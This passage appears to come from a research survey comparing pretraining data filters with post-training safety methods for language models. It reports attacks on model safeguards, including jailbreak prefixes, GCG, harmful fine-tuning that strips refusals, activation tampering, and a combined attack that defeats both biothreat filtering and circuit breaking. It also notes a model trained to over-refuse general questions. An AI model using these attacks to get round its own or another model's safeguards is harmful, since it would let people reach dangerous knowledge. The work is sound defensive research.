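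The researchers' alternative is Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to add a label after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm. The text ends after an unsafe label. They add the same labels to the SFT answers, so the model learns to label its own text as it writes and to stop if the text becomes harmful. In MedSafetyWorld, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% while accuracy stayed at 75.0%.

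They then tested the method on real text, pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. This time they built all four models needed to measure an interaction. The table shows how often a judge model found harmful compliance under three attacks, one that supplies the start of the answer and two that use GCG on different sets of requests:

| Where the reflections appear | Supplied start | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
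|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 35.70% | 21.19% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 60.15% | 22.37% |
| SFT only | 17.68% | 7.41% | 4.89% |
| Both stages | 7.47% | 1.56% | 2.89% |

The interactions are −11.4, −30.3 and −3.2 percentage points, so the two stages reinforce each other under every attack, and this also holds when they are measured as ratios or in log-odds. This is the clearest reinforcement in the experiments so far, but the reason is fairly specific. If SFT teaches a model to answer without reflections, nothing prompts the model to use the ones it learned in pretraining, so they don't help on their own. They even seem to have made the model more vulnerable to GCG on AdvBench.

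For a developer who already uses reflections in SFT, adding them to pretraining brings a further gain of 10.2 points under the attack with a supplied start. The extra practice seems to help the model recognise harm. In a separate test, the model with reflections in both stages caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in SFT. The advantage held at four model sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the SFT-only model's ability to recognise harm improved quickly with size, so the benefit of adding reflections to pretraining could be smaller at the size of a commercial assistant.

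These results concern attacks on a model whose weights stay fixed. The results differed after further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model with reflections only in SFT was about as robust as the one with reflections in both pretraining and SFT, so adding them in pretraining made little difference that the test could detect. After fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, the model with reflections only in SFT soon stopped using them, while the other mostly kept them.

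However, Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that a company controls the fine-tuning, so for both models they mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and made each answer begin with the token that opens a reflection. Removing both measures raised the attack success rate of the model with reflections in both stages from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They didn't report the same test for the model with reflections only in SFT, so it is unclear whether the reflections in pretraining would still have helped.

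The two teams' attack success rates can't be compared directly. On the passage-completion test that Maini and colleagues released, the later team's standard base model had a rate of 9.9%, below both the 11% that Maini's team reported for its safety-pretrained model and the 44% for its standard one. The corpora and amounts of training differed, and the judging may have too.

### Why a model might drift back

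One explanation for these losses is that language models are elastic. After fine-tuning moves a model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, further fine-tuning lets it return to that behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this explanation using the theory of data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ needs a code of about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model with limited capacity saves the most bits overall by keeping codes short for the text that makes up most of its training data, and pretraining data vastly outweighs alignment data. Li, Tang and colleagues summarize the theory as implying that fine-tuning undermines alignment in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

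Suppose pretraining used 100 billion tokens and safety training used 100 million. If the inverse proportion held exactly, a round of fine-tuning would disturb the model's fit to the safety data a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Refusals learned in SFT would be among the first behaviors lost, while refusals scattered through the pretraining corpus would mostly remain. The gains from the two stages would then overlap right after post-training but become distinguishable after further fine-tuning, as they did after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

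The theory also suggests why filtering alone might not help. A filtered corpus contains few harmful requests and hardly any refusals, so a model that reverts to what it learned from that corpus has no earlier habit of refusing.

But several results don't fit a simple version of the argument. The harmful fine-tuning that raised the attack success rate to 79.5% used only 330 requests, repeated over several passes, while pretraining used 100 billion tokens full of reflections. If dataset size were decisive, the reflections should have held up much better. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* also didn't drift back after benign fine-tuning.

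Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that the content of the new data also matters a great deal. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the model's internal activations for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents compliance. They then scored ordinary fine-tuning examples by how far each answer would push the model in that direction, relative to the model's own likely answer.

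Llama 3 8B originally complied with 12.75% of the harmful requests in one test. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, it complied with 91%, compared with 2% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. Both sets were nominally harmless and equally large, so a pull back towards pretraining can't explain both results without considering what the examples teach.

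Zhang and colleagues also examined Llama 3's activations after benign fine-tuning. The activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had moved towards compliance. Apparently the model could still distinguish harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them. This could be a partial return to the pretrained model's behaviour of continuing whatever text came before. It could equally have been learned from thousands of fine-tuning examples in which the assistant always does as it's told. Elasticity therefore seems a reasonable explanation of why safety training is fragile, but a poor guide to how much of it a particular dataset will undo.

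### Filtering and replay during later fine-tuning

If some harmless examples do most of the damage, a developer can filter the fine-tuning data itself. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from Dolly and 10,000 from Alpaca, another instruction dataset, and removed the fifth with the highest scores. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, all / filtered | Dolly, all / filtered |
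|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 23.75% / 14.25% | 79.00% / 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 61.75% / 32.50% | 80.50% / 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50% | 61.75% / 26.75% | 78.50% / 51.25% |

The filter helped every time, but it rarely brought a model close to its original safety. On Dolly, all three models still complied with about half or more of the harmful requests. The benefit doesn't seem to come from having less data, because a rival filter that removed the same share of Dolly only lowered Llama 3.1's compliance rate from 80.5% to 78.75%. The figures for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly need checking. On all three safety tests, they match the paper's results for Llama 3 with a different filter, which suggests a copying error.

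Another approach is replay, which mixes safety examples into the new data so that the model keeps training on refusals. Developers rarely publish their original safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the model to recreate it. The model writes requests about safety topics and answers them. The researchers discard odd, repetitive or irrelevant requests and use a second model to find unsafe answers, which they revise instead of deleting. They then replace 10% of the fine-tuning data with these examples.

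One study fine-tuned four released models on five tasks, including GSM8K, and repeated each run three times. Averaged over the tasks, replaying recreated safety examples cut the share of harmful answers from 6.28% to 0.58% for Llama 3, from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5, from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral and from 0.95% to 0.50% for OLMo 2. Only OLMo 2 has public safety data, and replaying that original data gave 0.60%, so the recreated examples were at least as good for that model.

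The choice of replayed examples also matters. When Fang and colleagues replayed answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, Llama 3's rate rose to 31.60%, five times the rate without replay. With recreated examples, accuracy on the new tasks usually fell by less than a point, though Mistral lost about nine points on one of the five tasks.

Replay appears to work better than filtering, but the two studies used different datasets and safety tests. A fair comparison would test each method on the same fine-tuning run. A developer could also combine the methods, since filtering removes examples that encourage compliance and replay adds examples that encourage refusal.

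Neither study varied pretraining. Both started from released models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, so they can't show whether a gain from pretraining would add to the protection from filtering or replay. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) doesn't test this either. Its method uses DPO, but during training it removes neurons that refusals depend on rather than data, and the paper leaves harmful fine-tuning out of scope.

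The closest experiment to a combined test is the one with reflections, which included about 30 replayed examples in every round of fine-tuning. With these examples, the model that had reflections only in SFT held up under fine-tuning on GSM8K as well as the model that had them in both pretraining and SFT. This hints that replay and pretraining provide some of the same protection. But the researchers removed the replayed examples and the forced opening token together, so the effect of replay alone is unknown.

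Fine-tuning the standard and safety-pretrained models from *Safety Pretraining* on GSM8K, with and without 10% replay, would test this without any new pretraining. If replay kept the standard model's attack success rate near zero, the 30-point advantage of safety pretraining would disappear again. Safety pretraining would then matter mainly for models with public weights, because their developers can't make others include the replayed examples when fine-tuning.

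## Removing dangerous knowledge as well as training refusals

A model that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons may still know the answers, and fine-tuning that weakens its refusals can expose that knowledge. Filtering out the relevant text before pretraining leaves the model with much less to reveal. Filtering dangerous knowledge limits a model's capability (what it is able to do), while refusal training changes its propensity (what it usually does when asked). Filters for toxic text or for text about misbehaving AI mostly target propensity, as preference training does, which may partly explain why their gains overlapped or conflicted with those of post-training.

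### What separate targets would predict

Suppose a model gives a useful harmful answer only if it knows the answer, which has probability $k$, and is willing to give it, which has probability $w$. If the two are independent, the harmful rate is

$$h = k\,w$$

If $k$ is 80% and $w$ is 50%, the rate is 40%. A filter that halves $k$ lowers the rate to 20%, refusal training alone, by cutting $w$ to 12.5%, lowers it to 10%, and the two together lower it to 5%. These are the same four rates as in the invented example used earlier to define an interaction. So the gains don't add in percentage points even when the targets are completely separate. They overlap by 15 points and are independent only when measured as ratios.

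The filter matters much more when refusals fail. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model comply every time, $w$ is 1 and the harmful rate is 80% without the filter and 40% with it. For a developer who already trains refusals, the filter then lowers the rate by 40 percentage points instead of 5. If the attacker instead supplies the missing facts, $k$ is 1 and the filter does nothing, but refusal training keeps the rate at 12.5%. Neither defence works against an attacker who can do both.

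Knowledge and willingness may not be independent, though. A model might need to know something about a subject to recognise which requests to refuse. If so, filtering would lower $k$ but raise $w$.

There is some evidence that removing knowledge and training refusals can at least be separated. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, examined models after unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase knowledge. In one model, disabling the internal direction behind refusals cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but the score on a test of dangerous biology didn't recover. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Results for the other unlearned models were less clean, and the study didn't involve a pretraining filter.

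### A filter for biothreat knowledge

The main test of a knowledge filter is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats but still understand ordinary biology.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. In the second, a smaller classifier decides whether to remove each flagged document. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter is the same in pretraining but uses the classifier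 in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even with both stages used throughout, building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a shorter training run can't explain their lower scores.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology knowledge that is fairly harmless but correlates with more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

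### Filtering and circuit breaking, separately and together

The study's post-training method is circuit breaking. It trains small add-on weights to keep the model's internal activations the same on harmless text and to push them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text. This disrupts the model's processing of the harmful subject. A variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to draw out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

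EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page documenting the released models, gives scores for every combination. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last, which averages four tests of general ability.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
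| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 54.11% |
| Both | 25.00% | 26.12% | 52.60% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% | 56.43% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.76% | 23.98% | 56.60% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the filter alone lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, circuit breaking alone by 13.5, and the two together by 18.0, which is 3.1 points less than the sum. The model with both defences scores 25.0%, the same as guessing, so the combined reduction had no room to be larger. If each defence had removed the same share of above-chance accuracy as it does alone, the model with both would have scored 27.6%. With 868 questions, the difference between 27.6% and 25.0% could easily be noise.

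On the cloze test, the model with both methods scores 1.7 points worse than the model with the filter alone. This is probably noise too, rather than a conflict between the methods, because the filtered model was already at chance. When circuit breaking includes adversarial training, adding the filter makes no measurable difference on either test. These results are compatible with independent effects, but they can't show much more because almost every combination scores near the floor.

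The methods also lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test, by 1.7 points for the filter, 1.3 for circuit breaking and 5.5 for the two together. The combined drop was larger than the sum of the separate drops, so some of the drop on the biology questions may reflect general damage. With the version that used adversarial training, the combined drop was 2.8 points, which was less than the sum of the separate drops.

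None of these models had been trained to follow instructions or to refuse requests. Circuit breaking is a post-training method, but it uses no preference pairs and makes a model incoherent on a subject rather than unwilling to discuss it. The study therefore tests whether filtering adds to a post-training safeguard, and any conclusion about preference training must rest on analogy. EleutherAI suggests applying ordinary post-training to the models as future work.

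### Which attacks each defence withstands

The attacks are more informative than the plain tests because they raise scores above chance again. In outline, the results in *Deep Ignorance* were:

| Attack | Filter | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Helps somewhat | Helps more | Robust |
| Tampering with internal activations | Weak on multiple choice, strong on cloze | With adversarial training, better on multiple choice and worse on cloze | More resistant than the filter alone |
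| Fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Holds up well | Fails much sooner | Similar to the filter, perhaps slightly better |
| Relevant text in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, then relevant text in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The fine-tuning attack ran for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, that the filtered models' performance can improve under the attack but stays well below that of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which had left the knowledge in the model.

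The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped a model from using the abstract, even though it contained the answer.

This is close to what the simple formula predicts. Supplying the text restores the missing knowledge, which leaves only circuit breaking to help, while fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and leaves only the filter. Doing one after the other defeats both, and there was no sign that having two defences made either harder to remove. The gains add in the sense that the combination covers more kinds of attack, but it only protects against attackers who can't combine them.

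How much the fine-tuning result matters depends on who might attack. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than the computing power for more steps. The creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Nobody knows how much genuinely dangerous text an attacker would need.

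### Whether filters work on tendencies

If the distinction between capability and tendency matters, a filter for harmful text in general should protect a model less than a filter for specific facts. The researchers tested this on two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one standard and one filtered. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked on both models.

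The researchers suspect that facts are easier to filter out because they appear in only a small part of the corpus. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because they used different tests and their models differ in size and training. But within the smaller study, filtering gave little benefit against the same attacks on the same kind of model, which fits the hypothesis.

The results of adding documents support the same conclusion. In *Alignment Pretraining*, which targeted a tendency, adding stories about well-behaved AI did far more than filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers added scientific papers rewritten with false facts to the filtered corpus, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge even harder to recover. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores, perhaps because they made the model familiar enough with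 the subject to guess better.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document about cheese-making may contain one sentence about food poisoning, but a document filter must keep or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

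They tested two versions. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text, so the model can use them as context, but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a blank marker, so the model can't use them as context either. To find the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, and labelled tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier that needs little compute on those labels.

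Token filtering is more precise than document filtering because medical text is spread thinly across documents. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much filtering slowed their learning of medical text. If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C_b$, the slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, and for the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

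The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it measures how well the model predicts medical tokens, which is the ability the filter directly targets. But other tests also showed a loss of medical ability. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while doing slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects. With token filtering, their written answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often.

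Filtered knowledge was again harder to restore than unlearned knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuning a model back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute, so the growing slowdown doesn't mean that attacks get harder in every respect.

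### Teaching refusals on an unfamiliar subject

A filtered model without refusal training will usually still try to answer questions about the removed material. One of the models trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism. Refusal training could therefore improve a filtered model even when no dangerous knowledge remains, provided the model can still identify which questions to refuse.

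To test this, Rathi and Radford took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already been trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The results on new questions varied with the filter:

- After token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions.
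- After loss masking, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- After document filtering, it learned the task poorly and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

So token removal seems to reinforce refusal training. Before that training, the models presumably refused few health questions. If so, the filter alone added few or no refusals but doubled the gain from training. The result held across three random seeds for the refusal training, though these don't cover variation in pretraining.

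This is the opposite of what happened with toxic text, where a cleaner corpus made a model harder to detoxify. Rathi and Radford suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. To refuse medical questions, a filtered model only has to separate tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. Abusive text is made of ordinary words the model has already seen, so the model has to judge how they are used.

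A further test supports this. Simple classifiers distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well using the filtered models' activations as using those of the unfiltered models. With the filtered models' activations, though, they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions but might struggle to teach it to refuse questions about one area of medicine and answer those about another.

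If unfamiliarity triggers the refusals, the model might also refuse harmless questions on other subjects it has rarely seen. The general questions in this test were too ordinary to reveal that. For the same reason, the model might refuse less once an attacker has supplied information on the subject or fine-tuned the model on it, and the two defences would then fail together. Rathi and Radford say their results suggest that safeguards before and after pretraining can compound, but they measured refusals without testing the combined model under attack. They also trained the refusals by imitation, so it is still unknown whether preference pairs would work as well.

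### Objections to filtering knowledge

Filtered models easily use text in the prompt, which is a serious weakness if they can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* argues that if a search tool can find the information, so can a person, and the model then adds little. That seems right for isolated facts but less convincing for a capable agent that could find, combine and explain many sources. The paper's test doesn't settle this because its questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

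Much of the filtered knowledge also has good uses, such as developing vaccines. A company that controls access to its model could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and keeping a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to pretrain twice, because restoring the knowledge should take fairly little compute for someone who has the removed text, though it would still take an attacker a lot. Neither arrangement helps researchers who need to run an open model themselves.

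How much useful knowledge a filter removes depends on how selective it is. On a test set that included web documents, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A far more selective version of the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, yet achieved about 60% of the strong filter's gain on the cloze test and 65% on multiple choice. A developer who plans to add a strong post-training safeguard might reasonably prefer the selective filter, although the fine-tuning results are for the stricter filters.

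Classifiers can also make the opposite error and let dangerous text through. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, since a large enough model can learn harmless subjects from what is left, but removing more text also hurt performance on everything else. Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it roughly ten times less effective.

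Very large models could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. Filtering became more effective with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion. They cite Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as also finding that document filters suppress knowledge about weapons.

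Developers of larger models could provide better evidence by reporting the effects of filtering and post-training separately and together. When EleutherAI announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, it noted that some developers, including OpenAI for its GPT-OSS models, had reported filtering for safety. None of them described their methods, how much text they removed, or precisely how much the filter reduced the model's capabilities. Reflection's report on Beam also has no comparison with an unfiltered model.

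## Filtering preference pairs before direct preference optimisation

Most of the filters so far removed pretraining text. A developer can also remove preference pairs before DPO, but the test with four models only partly works here. Removing bad pairs has no effect unless the developer then trains on the rest, so the model with "filtering alone" is the same as the baseline. It makes more sense to compare the filter with another improvement to preference training, such as a loss that tolerates wrong labels, or new answers from the model itself. If both fix the same problem, their gains should overlap.

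### What wrong labels do to the target

Suppose that 90% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, but random mistakes flip 20% of the recorded labels. Write $p$ for the true preference and $\varepsilon$ for the share of flips. The recorded preference is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

or 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

The DPO loss depends on $\Delta = s_\theta(x,A) - s_\theta(x,B)$, the difference between the two answers' scores. Averaged over the recorded labels, it is

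$$-\tilde p \log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\tilde p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tilde p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = \tilde p$. DPO therefore pushes $\Delta$ toward the log-odds of the recorded preference, $\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$.

| Flipped labels | Recorded preference for A | Log-odds DPO aims at |
|---|---|---|
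| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |

A filter that cuts the flips from 20% to 5% recovers about two thirds of what the noise removed. The scores include the factor $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and clean labels, DPO should raise the model's log-odds of writing A instead of B by 22 over the reference model's. With 20% flips, it should still raise them, but only by 10.5, less than half as much.

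This argument is about averages, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so a flexible model can memorise a wrong label. The argument also covers only random flips, and $p$ itself is wrong if annotators consistently reward long answers.

A filter can remove too much. Reaching 5% means removing about 16 of every 20 flipped labels and no correct ones. If the filter instead discards every label that disagrees with the majority, it also removes the labels of the 10% of judges who really prefer B. The recorded preference for A then becomes 100%, and DPO no longer has a finite target. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, describe both effects for a simple linear reward model. Noise shrinks the model's parameters towards zero, and choosing pairs with large margins inflates them. They want the inflation to offset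 the shrinkage, but note that training then needs regularisation or early stopping.

### Correcting the loss instead of the data

A developer who knows the flip rate can leave the data alone and change the loss. Write $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the ordinary loss when the label favours A. The corrected version is

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

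It gives the recorded label extra weight and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. If the true label is A, the dataset records A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the two cases, the terms in $\ell(-\Delta)$ cancel:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)$$

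With enough data, the corrected loss therefore has its minimum near 2.20 despite the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed one such robust loss, rDPO, in 2024.

In the example, the target is 1.05 for plain DPO and 1.82 for DPO on filtered data. The corrected loss has a target of 2.20 with or without filtering. Filtering could still make training with the corrected loss steadier, because the correction makes each update noisier when more labels are flipped. The loss's two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped, compared with 1.06 and −0.06 at 5%.

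The two methods can even conflict. If the developer filters the flipped labels down to 5% but leaves $\varepsilon$ at 20%, the best value of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is (0.86 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs.

Label smoothing adds the opposite label's loss, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. On the unfiltered data, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 20\%$ lowers the target further, from 1.05 to 0.59. Smoothing keeps a model from fitting individual labels too closely, but it doesn't correct the bias.

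### What each selection rule removes

Real filters have no direct record of which labels were flipped, so they rely on a score that may reflect a wrong label, a poor prompt, two equally bad answers or a pair the model can't learn from. Two fairly simple rules date from 2024. Gao, Alon and Metzler filtered by confidence, dropping pairs where the preference was close to a coin toss. Filtered DPO, by Morimura and colleagues, drops a pair if the model's own answer is already better than the chosen one.

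Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), removes pairs that are too hard for the model. The researchers split the data in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this three times, which gives six models and three scores per pair, then keep the pairs with the lowest average loss.

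Deng and colleagues' method, BeeS, looks for pairs with small or contradictory margins. One margin comes from an external reward model. Another, the implicit margin, comes from a 3-billion-parameter language model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and measures how much that training raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The two margins correlate only weakly on UltraFeedback. BeeS converts each into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combines them:

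$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two scores of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while scores of 0.9 and 0.05 combine to only 0.32, so one very low score is usually enough to push a pair down the ranking.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare eight more rules. The table shows what the main ones remove:

| Rule | Removes a pair if |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher |
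| Reward gap | it has one of the smallest margins under reward models trained on the same data |
| Unanimous vote | all six public reward models prefer the rejected answer |
| Majority vote | more than half of the six prefer it |
| Prompt complexity | its prompt covers few distinct topics or intentions |
| Instruction-following gap | the prompt does little more to predict the chosen answer than the rejected one |

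For five of the eight rules they also tested flipping the suspicious labels instead of removing the pairs, which makes 13 methods in all.

### How the thirteen methods compare

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers four preference datasets, five base models and eight training algorithms. In the main test, they trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO. A reward model that none of the filters used then scored the trained model's answers. The majority vote gave the best average reward on every dataset:

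| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

No other cleaning method improved the average reward on all four datasets. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, the average reward rose in only 22 of 52 cases. Removing pairs helped in 19 of 32 cases, but flipping labels helped in just 3 of 20.

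Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had bad prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to list products without any data about them. Flipping the label can't fix such pairs, so the derivation above covers only part of what a good filter does.

Some results are hard to believe. The unanimous vote removes only some of the pairs that the majority vote removes, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority vote raised it to 8.48. The difference in filtering could be the real cause, but variation between training runs seems at least as likely, and the benchmark reports single figures without error ranges.

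GPT-4o also compared each cleaned model with the uncleaned one on 200 prompts. Models trained on data filtered by majority vote won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Ties count in the filter's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50% if some comparisons were tied. The model trained on data filtered by unanimous vote scored 52.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its collapse in reward. Cleaning also changed the SFT data, so the benchmark can't isolate how much of any gain came through DPO.

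### Whether the gain carries over to other losses

The majority vote's benefit seems to carry over. Across eight training algorithms and four datasets, removing the flagged pairs raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the size of the gain varied a lot. On UltraFeedback, it was 0.03 with KTO and 2.47 with ORPO. Selecting complex prompts was less reliable and helped in 25 cases.

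Changing the base model made a bigger difference. With DPO, the majority vote helped all five models on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered the reward in five of the ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

One of the eight algorithms is rDPO, which makes it possible to check whether filtering overlaps with a robust loss:

| Dataset | DPO, all / filtered | rDPO, all / filtered | Filter's gain, DPO / rDPO |
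|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 / 7.29 | 4.24 / 5.39 | 1.29 / 1.15 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 / 4.25 | 3.66 / 3.79 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 / 8.48 | 4.90 / 6.04 | 2.16 / 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 / 6.83 | 5.81 / 6.16 | 0.33 / 0.34 |

With rDPO, the filter still improved results about as much as before on three datasets and about half as much on the fourth. If random label flips were the main problem and rDPO corrected them, the filter should have helped little. But rDPO did worse than plain DPO on all four datasets, so it produced no gain that could overlap with the filter's. Its assumed flip rate may have been wrong, or the noise may not have been random. The majority vote also removes bad prompts, which correcting flipped labels cannot fix.

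A better test would start from a small, carefully checked dataset, flip a known share of the labels, and compare training with the filter, with a corrected loss that uses the right $\varepsilon$, with both, and with neither. The results on real data suggest that filtering is worth doing even with a robust loss, but they provide little evidence about the overlap that the mathematics predicts.

Yeh and Li suggest that noise-tolerant algorithms, such as KTO and rDPO, benefit more from selecting complex prompts than from removing wrong labels. This is plausible and fits the win-or-tie rates for rDPO on three of the four datasets. By average reward, however, each filter is better on two datasets.

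### Whether hard pairs help or harm

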